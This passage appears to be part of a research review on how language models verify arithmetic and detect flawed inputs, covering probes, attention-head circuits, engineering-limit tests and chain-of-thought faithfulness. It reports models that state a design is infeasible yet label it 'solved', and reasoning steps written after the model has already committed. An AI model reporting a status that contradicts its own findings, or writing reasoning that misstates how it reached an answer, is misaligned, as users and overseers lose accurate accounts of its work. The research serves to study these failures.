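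They also trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the correct sum, using 4,000 states for training and 800 for testing. All the states came from solutions with matching errors, so the probe couldn't succeed by copying a printed number. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B it succeeded only in the higher layers. A head in layer 12 can't use a sum that forms in those layers, even at a later word in the text.

A linear probe could still have missed a sum that the model computed earlier but represented in an unexpected format. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tested several formats on three-digit sums in Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. They trained probes to predict the first digit of the correct sum at the equals sign. A probe that treats the digit as a point on a straight line performed poorly. A probe that treats it as an angle on a circle, a classifier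 with a separate direction for each digit and a small neural network all exceeded 90% accuracy, but only in the deeper layers.

Sun and colleagues think those probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the result that is already in the state, though in principle the probes could have done the addition themselves. The team found that at layer 5 a small neural network could already read the digits of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. If the probes were adding, they should have been able to predict the sum there too.

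Using a probe on the model's late layers, researchers could often read the right digit even when the model was about to write a wrong one. They compared this probe with another for the model's own output and predicted its mistakes with about 90% accuracy or better. The same probes remained more than 80% accurate when the sums were steps in a word problem. When the researchers used them to decide which steps the model should redo, the model fixed up to 11% of its wrong steps and spoiled none of the right ones. The late layers therefore contain information that could expose a mistake, though here an outside program compared the probes.

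When a model computes the sum doesn't fully explain the differences between the models that judged Jane's problem. Phi-3-Mini catches the most matching errors, and a probe can find the sum in its middle layers, which is consistent with an earlier sum helping. But Bertolazzi and colleagues also report moderate probe accuracy in the middle layers of Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B, which catches the fewest. Also, a model that computes the sum too late to compare it with the printed one in the middle layers could still do so later, for example with a head in layer 24 at the end of the prompt. The low scores suggest that these models rarely do this successfully.

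### Supplying the sum early

If the model computes the sum too late to detect an error, making the sum available in an earlier layer should help. Qwen reads numbers one digit at a time, so at the first digit of the printed sum it predicts the second. For 5 + 8, its late-layer state at that position should therefore contain a 3. Bertolazzi and colleagues added the layer 22 state from the first digit to layer 1 at the second digit, where the text wrongly has a 6.

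Accuracy on matching errors rose from 12% to about 93%. Accuracy on solutions where only the printed sum was wrong did not fall much. Similar additions produced large gains in Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3-Mini, but only modest gains in Llama-3.2-3B, which doesn't split numbers into digits.

The addition may work by giving the consistency heads a mismatch to find, since the printed sum's position now carries a 3 as well as a 6, while the final answer carries only a 6. If so, the same heads can help check the arithmetic once they receive the right number. Alternatively, adding any large, unrelated vector might disturb the match and make the model answer "invalid". The high score on pairs is evidence against this if the correct solutions received the same addition, because the model must still have accepted them. A stricter control would add a state that predicts a 6. If the mismatch explanation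 is right, the model should then go back to accepting the solution in which 16 appears twice.

A forward pass never moves a state from layer 22 back to layer 1, so the model doesn't make this repair by itself. But writing out the sum before the verdict would have a similar effect.

*RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of models that review hardware designs, found a similar pattern in the behaviour of newer models. When asked to give its verdict first, Gemma 4 31B called one design correct with full confidence, then worked out the design's truth table and found that it computed the wrong function. When the models had to reason before giving a verdict, one class of self-contradictions disappeared in all 12 models. These results fit the idea that a model can give a verdict before doing the computation the verdict should depend on, though they don't reveal the mechanism inside the models.

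### How far the evidence goes

The evidence suggests that the four small models rely on a surface cue rather than checking the arithmetic. They usually accept the solution in which the wrong result, 16, appears twice, even though they can add 5 and 8. That failure alone doesn't identify the cue, because the models might be responding to how familiar the text is. Agreement between the numbers is the best-supported explanation, because the consistency heads respond to it and changing those heads changes the verdict.

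This cue is unusually useful in this task. The numbers always start with 1, and in ordinary training text a final answer usually repeats the result of the preceding sum. A model can therefore catch most careless errors by comparing two digits. Longer calculations or proofs may not allow such a simple comparison, so the result doesn't imply that models judge all reasoning this way.

Attribution patching can miss important components, and Bertolazzi and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits may be incomplete. In the pairs they used to search for circuits, the truth of the solution and the agreement between its numbers changed together, so they needed the later test on matching errors to separate the two.

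Phi-3-Mini's results show that the account is incomplete even for these models. It handled 41% of the pairs with matching errors correctly, although comparing the printed numbers can't reveal such errors. Its score varied with the template, with a standard deviation of 18 points. It may use a partial check of the sum, the familiarity of the equation or some other cue, and the consistency heads don't explain which.

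### Whether a circuit predicts failures

Bertolazzi and colleagues built their circuits only from pairs that the model judged correctly. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) asked in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* whether circuits that reproduce a model's correct answers also reproduce its mistakes. They ran each circuit without the rest of the model and counted how often it gave the same answer as the full model, with separate counts for prompts the model got right and prompts it got wrong.

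Researchers tested four circuits in GPT-2 small on a name-completion task by replacing all activations outside each circuit with their averages. The circuits reproduced 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's right answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its wrong ones. The best-known circuit, which researchers had assembled by hand, recovered 95.6% of the average performance but only 15.2% of the errors. Because the task has two possible answers, the circuit gave the right name in the other 84.8% of the cases the model got wrong. It therefore doesn't explain most of the model's errors.

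The model makes few errors on this task, 884 in 100,000 test prompts, so an average can easily hide them. But a circuit can reproduce errors poorly even when they are common. On a set of difficult science questions, 38.4% of the examples used to find a circuit in Gemma-2-2B were errors. A circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80.3% of its right answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

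Circuits agree with the model less often on its errors than on its right answers, partly because errors are often close decisions. When the margin is small, a small difference between the circuit and the model can flip the answer. For one Llama circuit, agreement was 80.0% on right answers and 54.9% on errors. When Zhang and colleagues counted only right answers with margins similar to those of the errors, agreement on right answers fell to 46.7%, so the gap disappeared. In the name-completion task, however, a gap remained after this correction.

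Zhang and colleagues then searched for the missing causes of GPT-2's errors. They restored the outputs of omitted attention heads at 63 combinations of head and position. On new prompts, the circuit's agreement with the model's errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement on right answers fell by only 0.41 points. Random additions with a similar structure reached at most 41.3% agreement with the errors.

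Some of the restored heads carried information about the object in the sentence, which should not affect who receives it. When the researchers gave these heads the object "snack" instead of the original, such as a bone, the circuit switched to the right name on 107 of the 137 errors it had newly reproduced. The object had been influencing which name the model copied, and the original circuit had left this influence out.

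By this standard, the consistency-head account has passed an important test, but a stricter one remains open. The account correctly predicted that models would accept solutions with matching errors, a kind of failure not used to find the circuits. The stricter test would run the circuit alone on those solutions and compare each result with the full model's. In Phi-3-Mini, the circuit would have to reject the same solutions as the full model and accept the rest. Zhang and colleagues regard even exact agreement on errors as necessary but not sufficient, because two mechanisms can make the same mistakes.

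### Comparing an attempt with a stated target

In Jane's problem, neither printed number is a reliable standard for checking the other. In the CountDown puzzle, the standard is a target number, such as 28, which the model must reach by combining several given numbers, such as 20, 14 and 40, using arithmetic. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on this puzzle with reinforcement learning, rewarding right answers and the required format. The trained model tries one combination after another and marks each one as "this works" or "not" followed by the target.

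Lee and colleagues looked for attention heads that place at least 10% of their attention on the target when the model reaches a correct solution. They found 33 among the model's 576 heads, nearly all in layers 1 to 22 of 36. When they switched these heads off in 300 cases where the model had found and recognised a solution, it almost always failed to recognise the solution and kept searching. Switching off three of the heads, all in layer 17, had nearly the same effect.

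These heads appear to activate later MLP neurons that promote words such as "success". When Lee and colleagues switched off the three heads, these neurons' activity fell sharply, often to zero or below. Switching off the neurons made "this" less likely, but it remained the model's top choice. The researchers also found that switching off other small sets of heads disables verification, so they describe the three heads as a critical component rather than the whole circuit.

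Because the test used only cases where the model had found a correct solution, it shows that the heads matter for accepting correct solutions, but not what makes the model reject wrong ones. The results would be the same if the model answered "not" by default and the heads supplied only the evidence for a match.

When the model compares its result with the puzzle's target of 28 and bases its verdict on the outcome, it performs a genuine check of one requirement. The consistency heads perform almost the same operation on Jane's two numbers. However, the user sets the puzzle's target, while the final answer in Jane's solution may repeat an earlier mistake. Researchers therefore can't tell from the kind of head whether a comparison is a genuine check.

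The comparison also leaves other requirements unchecked. Suppose the model wrote "40 + 14 − 20 = 28" (the correct result is 34). Heads that only compare the stated result with the target would accept this attempt because the two match, and would likewise accept one that reached the target by using a number twice. Inserting such attempts into the model's reasoning would show whether it checks these requirements too. Lee and colleagues limit their claim to verification against something stated in the prompt, which they distinguish from verification that draws on the model's general knowledge.

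In the original Qwen2.5-3B, before the extra training, switching off heads that attend to the target also disrupted verification, but the three heads from layer 17 had a smaller effect. Reinforcement learning may therefore have strengthened an existing mechanism. The researchers' tests on other models suggest that the mechanism is less concentrated in larger ones. When they switched off 351 of the 1,920 heads in a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, it usually rejected its correct solution at first, then wrote "Wait" and accepted it. Something outside those heads, or the chance to reread its own text, allowed it to recover. Switching off nearly a fifth of the heads is also too broad an intervention to show exactly where the model checks its answer.

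### Confidence signals after an answer

For many questions, the model has no target to compare its answer with. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) studied factual questions, where the model has to judge an answer from what it knows. They had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions. They then showed it each answer again, had it classify the answer as correct or incorrect, and let it give another one.

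The second attempt raised accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%. When judging its first answers, the model accepted 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones. The model had always written the word it found most probable, so its word probabilities favoured its answer even when it was wrong. Among wrong answers, these probabilities did not help predict which ones the model would later reject (AUC 0.481).

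The model's state at the line break immediately after the answer was a better predictor of its verdict. Among wrong answers, a probe of this state at layer 30 predicted the verdict with an AUC of 0.958, compared with 0.715 for the best combination of behavioural measures, which included the model's stated confidence. The instruction to judge the answer comes later in the prompt and can't have influenced this state, so the model seems to evaluate an answer before it reads the instruction to do so.

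Kumaran and colleagues tested this signal by patching. They replaced the answer's tokens with average values, which almost eliminated the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original state at the line break in layer 30 brought back about 74% of that ability, and restoring the last token of the answer in layer 15 brought back nearly all of it. Restoring two later positions, where probes could also predict the verdict, brought back none of it.

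Replacing the line break's state with an average in an otherwise normal run didn't affect error detection. Damaging the answer's last token impaired it, and damaging both positions impaired it more. The state at the line break can therefore restore much of the behaviour but isn't necessary for it, probably because both positions carry the same information. It could also restore the behaviour by carrying the identity of the answer, which later layers would then evaluate. Kumaran and colleagues argue that the line break gives a cleaner view of the evaluation than the answer token does, but the experiment doesn't fully separate the evaluation from the answer's identity.

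The signal also doesn't have to come from the model retrieving the right answer and comparing it with the one given. The model was better at rejecting answers unrelated to the question than plausible wrong ones, and a general measure of how well an answer fits the question would produce the same pattern.

The model's internal state also seems to contain some information about whether the model can find a better answer. When Gemma replaced a wrong answer, the probe gave some indication of whether the new answer would be right, with an AUC of 0.614, while the behavioural measures did no better than guessing. The AUC was higher in Qwen 2.5 7B, at 0.774, and in Gemma on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, at 0.862.

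Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found a similar signal in written solutions to maths problems, but concluded that it is "diagnostic, not causal". In Qwen2.5-3B, a probe applied at the end of a solution predicted whether it was wrong with an AUC of 0.953 on new problems. AUCs for four other models ranged from 0.724 to 0.852. When Qwen2.5-3B rated its confidence in its own solutions, it gave wrong ones an average of 4.55 out of 5 and right ones 4.87.

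Some of this signal may reflect how hard the problem is. To control for difficulty, Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's average error score was 0.278 for right attempts and 0.481 for wrong ones. The gap was smaller in the 14-billion-parameter version, where the averages were 0.454 and 0.502. In a reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1, the scores for right and wrong attempts did not differ reliably.

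They then tried to use the signal to improve the solutions. Removing the error direction from the states raised accuracy by at most 4 points. Using the probe to choose among 12 attempts gave 62% accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 75% from taking the most common answer. Blending in states from a correct attempt reduced accuracy to zero at one setting.

The model may still use the signal despite these failures. A patch that destroys the model's output is a poor test of any particular component, and subtracting the error direction raised accuracy from 33% to 47% on one small set of problems in Qwen2.5-7B. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a state affects the verdict on an answer, while Yuan and colleagues tested whether changing a state improves reasoning. A model could use a signal to recognise a bad answer without being able to correct that answer.

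### Evidence from larger models

No published study seems to have searched directly for consistency heads in larger models. The closest evidence comes from *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which inserted false sums such as "3 + 4 = 6" into the reasoning of four models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models then continued from the mistake and gave a final answer.

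On school maths problems, the three models based on DeepSeek-R1 explicitly corrected the error less than 6% of the time. In 55% to 78% of cases, their written reasoning reached a wrong conclusion but their final answer was right. In one example, the 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning ended at $20, but it correctly answered $18. If it had only matched its answer to its written conclusion, it would have answered $20, so these models must have used something other than the last number in their reasoning.

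The models might have ignored the faulty reasoning and solved the problem again. Phan and colleagues tested this by hiding the question, which forced the models to rely on that reasoning, and they still got some answers right. The researchers also found this recovery on new problems the models could not have memorised, but it was much weaker for mistakes the models made themselves. From the published percentages on the same kind of problem, the final answer was right in only about 5% to 11% of the cases where unaltered reasoning had reached a wrong conclusion. The inserted errors were often in problems the model could otherwise solve, so high recovery rates on them don't imply that models usually catch their own mistakes.

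To look for an internal cause, Phan and colleagues averaged the difference between states in recovered answers and states in answers that followed correct reasoning. On a set of olympiad-level problems, adding the resulting vector raised by about 5 points the share of faulty solutions in which the models found the error, and subtracting it lowered the share. The logit lens maps the vector to words such as "wrongly", "Nope" and "Wait". The vector may make the models readier to report errors without making their checks more accurate, and in Qwen3-4B it slightly reduced accuracy on correct solutions. But it also improved the overall score, so the extra error reports were at least partly well directed.

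A model's written check can also reflect a tendency to accept or reject a step that was present before the check began. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) studied models that write an assessment of each step in a solution. The model's internal state at the paragraph break before an assessment already encodes this tendency. Changing that state made the models stricter or more lenient, and could turn a superficial assessment into a detailed explanation of the mistake. These results leave open whether the model had found the mistake by the paragraph break or had only become more willing to look for one.

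Size may not determine whether a model checks properly. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models locate their own errors more precisely when they write their reasoning as separate steps. But *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that after training on verification, small models judge their own solutions much more accurately and also get better at judging other models' solutions. Repeating the consistency-head experiments before and after such training would show whether the models learned to use their own sums or only found better cues.

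## How models respond to inputs that are flawed

Researchers can test a model's behavior without access to its internal states, so they can study large commercial models that they couldn't trace. They give the model a flawed input, such as a beam carrying more load than it can bear, and see whether the model objects or answers anyway. The replies show how often the model rejects flawed inputs, whether it also rejects sound ones, and which changes to the question alter its verdict. The replies don't show which computation produced the verdict, but they can rule out some interpretations of a trace.

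### A model that always answers yes

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-0.6B sets of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed from them. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half differed from a valid one by a single edit, usually a negation. The model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

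The model's logit difference in favour of "yes" still tended to be higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, with an AUC of 0.887. But a general bias towards "yes" kept the difference positive for all 1,200 conclusions. When Villuri and colleagues raised the cut-off for "yes" from 0 to about 2.9, a value they had chosen using other logical structures, accuracy rose to 81%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had nearly the same effect, mostly because it removed the bias.

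A model can accept every flawed input because it can't tell flawed inputs from sound ones, or because its threshold for objecting is too high. The logit difference in Qwen3-0.6B never changes sign, so a researcher tracing the computation to find the layer where the verdict flips would find none, even though the model's scores respond to the flaw.

The threshold also complicates comparisons between probes and replies. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous from harmless clinical cases with an AUC of 0.982, while the model's replies detected only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper subtracts one figure from the other and calls the result a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does. But an AUC measures only how well a score ranks the cases, while a detection rate also depends on the threshold. A model whose output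 scores ranked the cases perfectly could still miss most hazards if its threshold for calling a case hazardous were too high. Comparing the probe's AUC with the AUC of the model's own output scores would be fairer.

### Beams and disks beyond their limits

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, measured calculation and rejection separately. They tested 12 models in 4,860 calls in October 2026, using two kinds of engineering problem with a limit that two independent solvers could compute. A steel beam collapses above a certain load, and a turbine disk bursts above a certain speed. Each problem states a load or speed at a chosen distance from the limit:

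margin = stated value / limit − 1

The beam problem asks for four quantities and a status, "solved" or "cannot solve". One quantity is the bending moment that remains after unloading, which has no valid value if the beam would have collapsed under the load. The ordinary prompt doesn't warn that some designs are impossible. The margin is the percentage by which the stated load exceeds the collapse load. If a beam collapses at 1.70 times its reference load and the problem states 2.21 times, the margin is +30%.

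In separate calls, Yang and Wang asked the models for the limit alone. They counted a calculation as precise enough if its error was less than half the distance between the stated value and the limit. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | Impossible beams rejected | Impossible disks rejected | Possible designs solved | Possible designs rejected | Limits precise enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
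| Opus 5.5 | 20/20 | 18/18 | 38/38 | 0/38 | 10/10 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 20/20 | 18/18 | 38/38 | 0/38 | 9/10 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 20/20 | 18/18 | 37/38 | 0/38 | 10/10 |
| Fable 5.1 | 15/20 | 17/18 | 38/38 | 0/38 | 10/10 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 19/20 | 10/18 | 6/38 | 18/38 | 8/10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2/20 | 17/18 | 38/38 | 0/38 | 10/10 |
| Opus 5 | 1/20 | 9/18 | 38/38 | 0/38 | 10/10 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0/20 | 5/18 | 36/38 | 0/38 | 9/10 |

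Anthropic's Opus 5 rejected only one of the 20 impossible beams. Its largest error in calculating a beam's limit was about 0.014%, yet it accepted beams 10% and 30% beyond collapse, so imprecise arithmetic can't explain those failures. The newer Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 38 impossible designs and none of the possible ones.

GPT-6-Luna rejected 19 of the 20 impossible beam designs, but it also rejected 15 of the 20 possible ones, so its rejections are weak evidence that it compared the load with the limit.

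Ambiguous wording may explain some of Opus 5's failures, but not most of them. The beam changes thickness at its middle support, and the problem doesn't say which section's strength applies there. Standard theory uses the weaker one, but using the stronger one would make all but six of the impossible beams possible. Rounding the stated values could also make the smallest violations disappear. Yang and Wang therefore reran the beams with wording that specified which strength to use at the support and said the data were exact. Opus 5 rejected 5 of 20, compared with none under the original wording in the same session.

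### Stating the flaw and reporting "solved"

Many of the replies that accepted an impossible design also described the problem with it. In one, Opus 5 wrote that the load exceeded the collapse load, gave the bending moment at the point of collapse, and set the status to "solved". After Yang and Wang clarified the wording, Opus 5 accepted an impossible beam in 15 replies and stated in 13 of them that the beam was infeasible.

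Across the original beams and disks, Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave 74 replies that accepted an impossible design. Of these, 27 stated the violation or gave a limit below the stated value. Another 29 fit an altered version of the problem, such as a beam with the stronger section at the support, and the other 18 showed no sign of a comparison with the limit. A fixed text rule sorted the replies, and a model from another family sorted 83 of 94 sampled replies the same way, so the exact counts are less certain than the overall pattern.

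Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, had already found this pattern with 30 pairs of problems. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push but not pull, so the beam's left end lifts off. The flawed version includes a gauge reading that puts that end below its starting position. Fable 5.1 pointed out the contradiction, ignored the gauge, solved the corrected problem and reported "solved". Sonnet 5 took the reading as confirmation that the end had stayed down. Three recent models failed to reject a flawed problem in 12 of 90 replies, but in 11 of those 12 they stated the flaw and answered a corrected problem.

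Noticing a flaw and rejecting the input are therefore separate outcomes for a tracing study. Suppose a researcher traces the logit difference between "solved" and "cannot solve" at the end of such a reply. The trace may show how the model chose a status, but the model may have compared the input with the limit hundreds of tokens earlier. Even if the logits for the two statuses never diverge, the model may still have found the flaw.

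### Asking only whether a design is possible

Yang and Wang next made 40 new beams and 40 new disks, half of them impossible, and stated all the assumptions. When asked only whether a beam could reach the stated load without collapsing, or a disk the stated speed without bursting, Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs and none of the possible ones. When it had to give full answers about the same designs, it accepted 21 of the 40 impossible ones. The difference was clearest for the 10 beams that were 0.03% or 0.1% beyond the limit. Opus 5 rejected all 10 when asked only about feasibility, but none when it had to give full answers.

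Gemini 3.8 Flash, which received only the beams, also rejected all 20 impossible beams and no possible ones when asked about feasibility. GPT-6-Luna, which received only the disks, rejected 14 of the 20 impossible disks and no possible ones on that question, although it had rejected 10 to 13 of the 20 possible disks in each set of full answers.

Yang and Wang found that Opus 5 rejected more impossible beams when they also asked for other beam quantities, which remain valid after a collapse. It rejected 14 of 20 when they asked for none of these quantities and 18 of 20 when they asked for three. This is evidence against the explanation that Opus 5 reports "solved" to avoid discarding the valid quantities, because it should then have rejected fewer beams when asked for more of them. Giving each quantity its own status raised rejections from 3 to 14 of 20 on the original beams, but had no consistent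 effect on new designs.

The behavioural results rule out some explanations but don't identify the right one. The feasibility question is a separate task, so a model that answers it correctly may not have made the same comparison while writing a full answer. A researcher with an open model that behaved similarly could find the internal states that determine its feasibility answer, then test whether those states also occur while it writes the full answer and affect that answer's status.

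### Cues that give a flaw away

A model could reject every beam with an unusually heavy load without calculating when any of them would collapse. To check whether this shortcut would work, Yang and Wang measured how well the stated load or speed alone separated possible designs from impossible ones. They used AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen impossible design has a higher stated value than a randomly chosen possible one, counting ties as half. It was between 0.48 and 0.57 in the main sets, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

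In the 30 earlier pairs it was between 0.94 and 1.00, after reversing the comparison for problems where the flaw lowered the value. The two problems in each pair differed only in a single value or assumption, which made the changed value a cue to the flaw. A model that sees one problem at a time can't learn this cue from the set, though its training might let it recognize some values as implausible. A probe trained on many of these problems could rely on the value alone and appear to detect impossibility.

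For the newer study, Yang and Wang drew the stated values for both groups from the same range and built each design around the required limit. They also trained classifiers on all the stated values and found no reliable cue, although each set had only 32 to 60 designs. Because the possible and impossible designs are independent draws, they differ in many numbers, so comparing the traces of any two would not isolate the flaw.

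Wording alone can also reveal a flaw. Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the input and found that a probe could still predict whether a conclusion was valid with an AUC of 0.817, because many false conclusions sounded implausible. When the false conclusions used the same words with the roles swapped, the AUC fell to 0.592 without the premises but was 0.915 with them. The swapped sentences are therefore much better evidence that the model relates the conclusion to its premises.

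A signal that detects flaws may still be a poor predictor of what the model will do. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) replaced an earlier answer in a chain of arithmetic problems with a wrong one. In all five model variants, a probe separated the corrupted chains from the clean ones with an AUC above 0.98, but it predicted little better than chance whether the error would make the final answer wrong.

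The probe's AUC rose from 0.5 to about 0.9 after a single layer. That seems too early for the model to have redone the arithmetic, so the probe may partly be detecting odd units or magnitudes. Goel and colleagues found that probes could also detect a type of error left out of their training, which is evidence against a cue specific to one type. The probe's output indicates only that the context looks corrupted, not that the model has noticed the error or will answer incorrectly.

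### Premises that supply a usable number

Some flawed inputs contain an unsupported claim instead of an impossible one. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, added such claims to questions about school maths problems. One problem gives no prices. When the question began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio" and asked for the total in dollars, the model replied that it couldn't determine this because the problem had no financial information. When it instead began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the model multiplied 14 by $3 and answered $42.

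The problem supports neither claim, but only the second supplies a number that the model can use. Madiraju tested four models with 2 to 26 billion parameters on 150 problems per condition. Half of the conditions used a person from the problem and half used someone new. In every comparison, the share of responses stating that the model couldn't answer was 8 to 30 percentage points lower when the claim supplied a usable number. In the smallest model, with a person from the problem, the share fell from 85% to 55%, and in the largest it fell from 91% to 79%.

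Madiraju cautions that accepting the price can be legitimate conditional reasoning. People often ask what would follow if something were true, and the prompt didn't instruct the models to reject claims missing from the original problem. The experiment therefore shows that whether the models object depends strongly on whether they have enough material to calculate an answer, not that they failed a required check. In some answers about a reading passage, the models attributed the invented claim to the passage itself, which is harder to defend.

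Models also respond differently to missing and invented material when they judge someone else's solution. The largest model rejected 29% of solutions with an invented fact, but only 5% of those with a deleted step and 2% of intact ones. Madiraju points out that accepting a solution with a deleted step can be reasonable if the reader can infer the step.

A researcher who traced the two questions about Jones would find a layer where "cannot be determined" and "$42" diverge. That layer might show where the price starts to affect the answer, but not whether the model checks that the problem supports the price. A third version, in which the original problem states the $3 price, would help test for this. If the model's states distinguish the supported price from the unsupported one, and changing that distinction changes whether the model objects, that is some evidence that the model checks.

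### Telling a model to challenge the question

Telling a model to look for false assumptions can help it catch them, but can also make it object to sound questions. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with real questions from an online forum, 120 with a false assumption and 120 without. Under an ordinary prompt, the model explicitly challenged none of the false assumptions. When told to point them out, it challenged 74% of them but also objected to 57% of the sound questions. In one objection, it said that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic.

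Wagner then used a probe on the model's internal states to decide which questions should get the instruction. The probe was trained on other questions from the same collection. As a control, Wagner gave the instruction to a random 35% of the questions, the same share that the probe selected.

| Questions that got the instruction | Llama-3.1-8B: false / sound challenged | Qwen2.5-7B: false / sound challenged |
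|---|---|---|
| All | 74% / 57% | 76% / 78% |
| A random 35% | 26% / 20% | 27% / 27% |
| The 35% chosen by the probe | 42% / 14% | 41% / 16% |

The instruction mostly made the models more likely to object, and Qwen became no better at telling questions with false assumptions from sound ones. The probe made objections somewhat more selective again. In Llama, the share of objections aimed at false assumptions rose from 56% to 75%, but the model then left more than half of the false assumptions unchallenged.

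This improvement doesn't show that the models use the signal themselves, because a probe outside the model chose its prompt. Wagner didn't intervene on the direction the probe reads. Wording also explains part of the signal. A classifier given only the words of the forum questions had an AUC of 0.59, compared with 0.69 to 0.73 for the probes in five models. On SelfAware, a separate set of answerable and unanswerable questions, the word classifier reached 0.87 and the probes 0.97 to 0.99, so the probes' higher scores there are weaker evidence of an internal judgment than they seem.

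### Choosing flawed inputs for a tracing study

A tracing study should start with a flawed input and a valid version that differs only in the flaw. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) shows that training a reasoning model on a single problem with a missing starting rate made it decline other unanswerable problems more often. Training it on the same problem with the sentence giving that rate restored did not, so the missing information caused the effect, rather than the problem's topic or style.

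Matched pairs don't have to contain an obvious cue. Suppose a researcher gives each of 20 beams a possible load, just below its limit, and an impossible load, just above it. If the limits are far enough apart, the impossible load on one beam will be lower than the possible load on the next stronger beam. The impossible load is then higher in 210 of the 400 comparisons between the two groups, so load alone gives an AUC of 0.525. Beam strength alone doesn't predict whether a load is possible, because each beam appears once in each group.

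Within every pair, however, the impossible version has the heavier load, so averaging the differences between the traces could yield a direction that represents load rather than impossibility. Adding a third version of each beam can separate the two. For a beam that collapses at a load factor of 2.0, the researcher could use load factors of 1.7, 1.9 and 2.1. Both steps add 0.2, but only the second crosses the limit. A state that represents load should change over both steps, while one that represents impossibility should change mainly over the second. In other pairs, the researcher could keep the load fixed and weaken the beam.

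The study should also include several kinds of flaw, because finding a missing quantity and finding an impossible one may require different computations. A mechanism found with one kind needs testing on the others. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) uses maths problems with deleted information, ambiguous information, unrealistic conditions, unrelated objects or no question. The study should also include the solution to Jane's problem that prints 16 twice, because it contains a false sum but not the mismatch that the consistency heads detect.

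For each pair of valid and flawed inputs, the researcher needs to ask separately for the underlying calculation, for a judgment of whether the input is possible, and for the full answer. The researcher should also specify in the prompt whether the model may accept claims that the source doesn't support. The valid versions then show whether the model rejects only flawed inputs. The study should keep the cases in which the model can do the calculation but accepts the flaw. Comparing these cases with successful rejections could show whether the model never checked the input against the calculation or checked it without changing the verdict.

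## Whether written reasoning steps track the computation

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a reader can look for a check in the text. Suppose a model judges the solution that prints 16 twice and writes, "5 + 8 is 13, but the solution has 16, so it is wrong." The sentence describes a check that the model may not have carried out. The model may have settled on "invalid" before it wrote the sentence. Its verdict may stay the same when someone deletes or alters the sentence. Or it might have written much the same sentence whatever numbers the problem contained.

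These possibilities need separate tests. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, point out that reasoning written after the model has reached its conclusion can still be faithful. A model could check the sum internally, reach a verdict and then report the check accurately. A verdict can also depend on a sentence that gives a misleading account of where its numbers came from.

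### Comparing the model's commitment with the text

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues compared when the correct answer appears in a model's internal state with when it appears in the written reasoning. They tested nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven reasoning benchmarks. At the end of each written step, they used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate state into token scores, to read the probability of the correct answer. They counted the model as committed if this probability was above 0.3, and the text as settled once the correct answer had appeared anywhere in it. Their agreement score is the share of steps at which these two labels match.

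In an example with invented numbers, Jane has 5 apples, picks 8 more and eats 4, so the correct answer is 9.

| Step | Text | Probability of "9" | Model committed | Answer in text | Labels match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jane starts with 5 apples. | 0.05 | no | no | yes |
| 2 | She picks 8 more, which makes 13. | 0.84 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | She then eats 4 of them. | 0.85 | yes | no | no |
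| 4 | 13 − 4 = 9. | 0.95 | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | So Jane has 9 apples left. | 0.97 | yes | yes | yes |

The labels match at three of the five steps, which gives an agreement of 60%. The average in the study was 61.9%.

Li and colleagues sorted 168,302 mismatch events into five overlapping types. In the largest type, which contains 58.0% of the events, the probability changes by less than 0.02, as at step 3. They call these steps "confabulated" and interpret them as text the model writes after it has settled on its answer. Another type, which they call hidden reasoning, contains 19.9% of the events. In these, the probability jumps without the answer appearing in the text, as at step 2.

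### What the agreement score can miss

The definitions of the two labels matter more than the threshold of 0.3. Moving the threshold anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5 changed average agreement by less than 0.3 percentage points.

The score tracks only the correct answer. If a model settles on a wrong answer immediately and writes ten more steps to justify it, the probability of the correct answer may stay low throughout and the correct answer may never appear. Both labels would then be "no" at every step, so they would agree perfectly.

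A step can also count as confabulated before the model has committed to an answer. The definition requires only a mismatch and a flat probability, and the probability can be flat near zero. Suppose the text mentions the correct answer at step 1 while listing possibilities, and the model settles on it at step 10. Most of the steps in between would count as confabulated.

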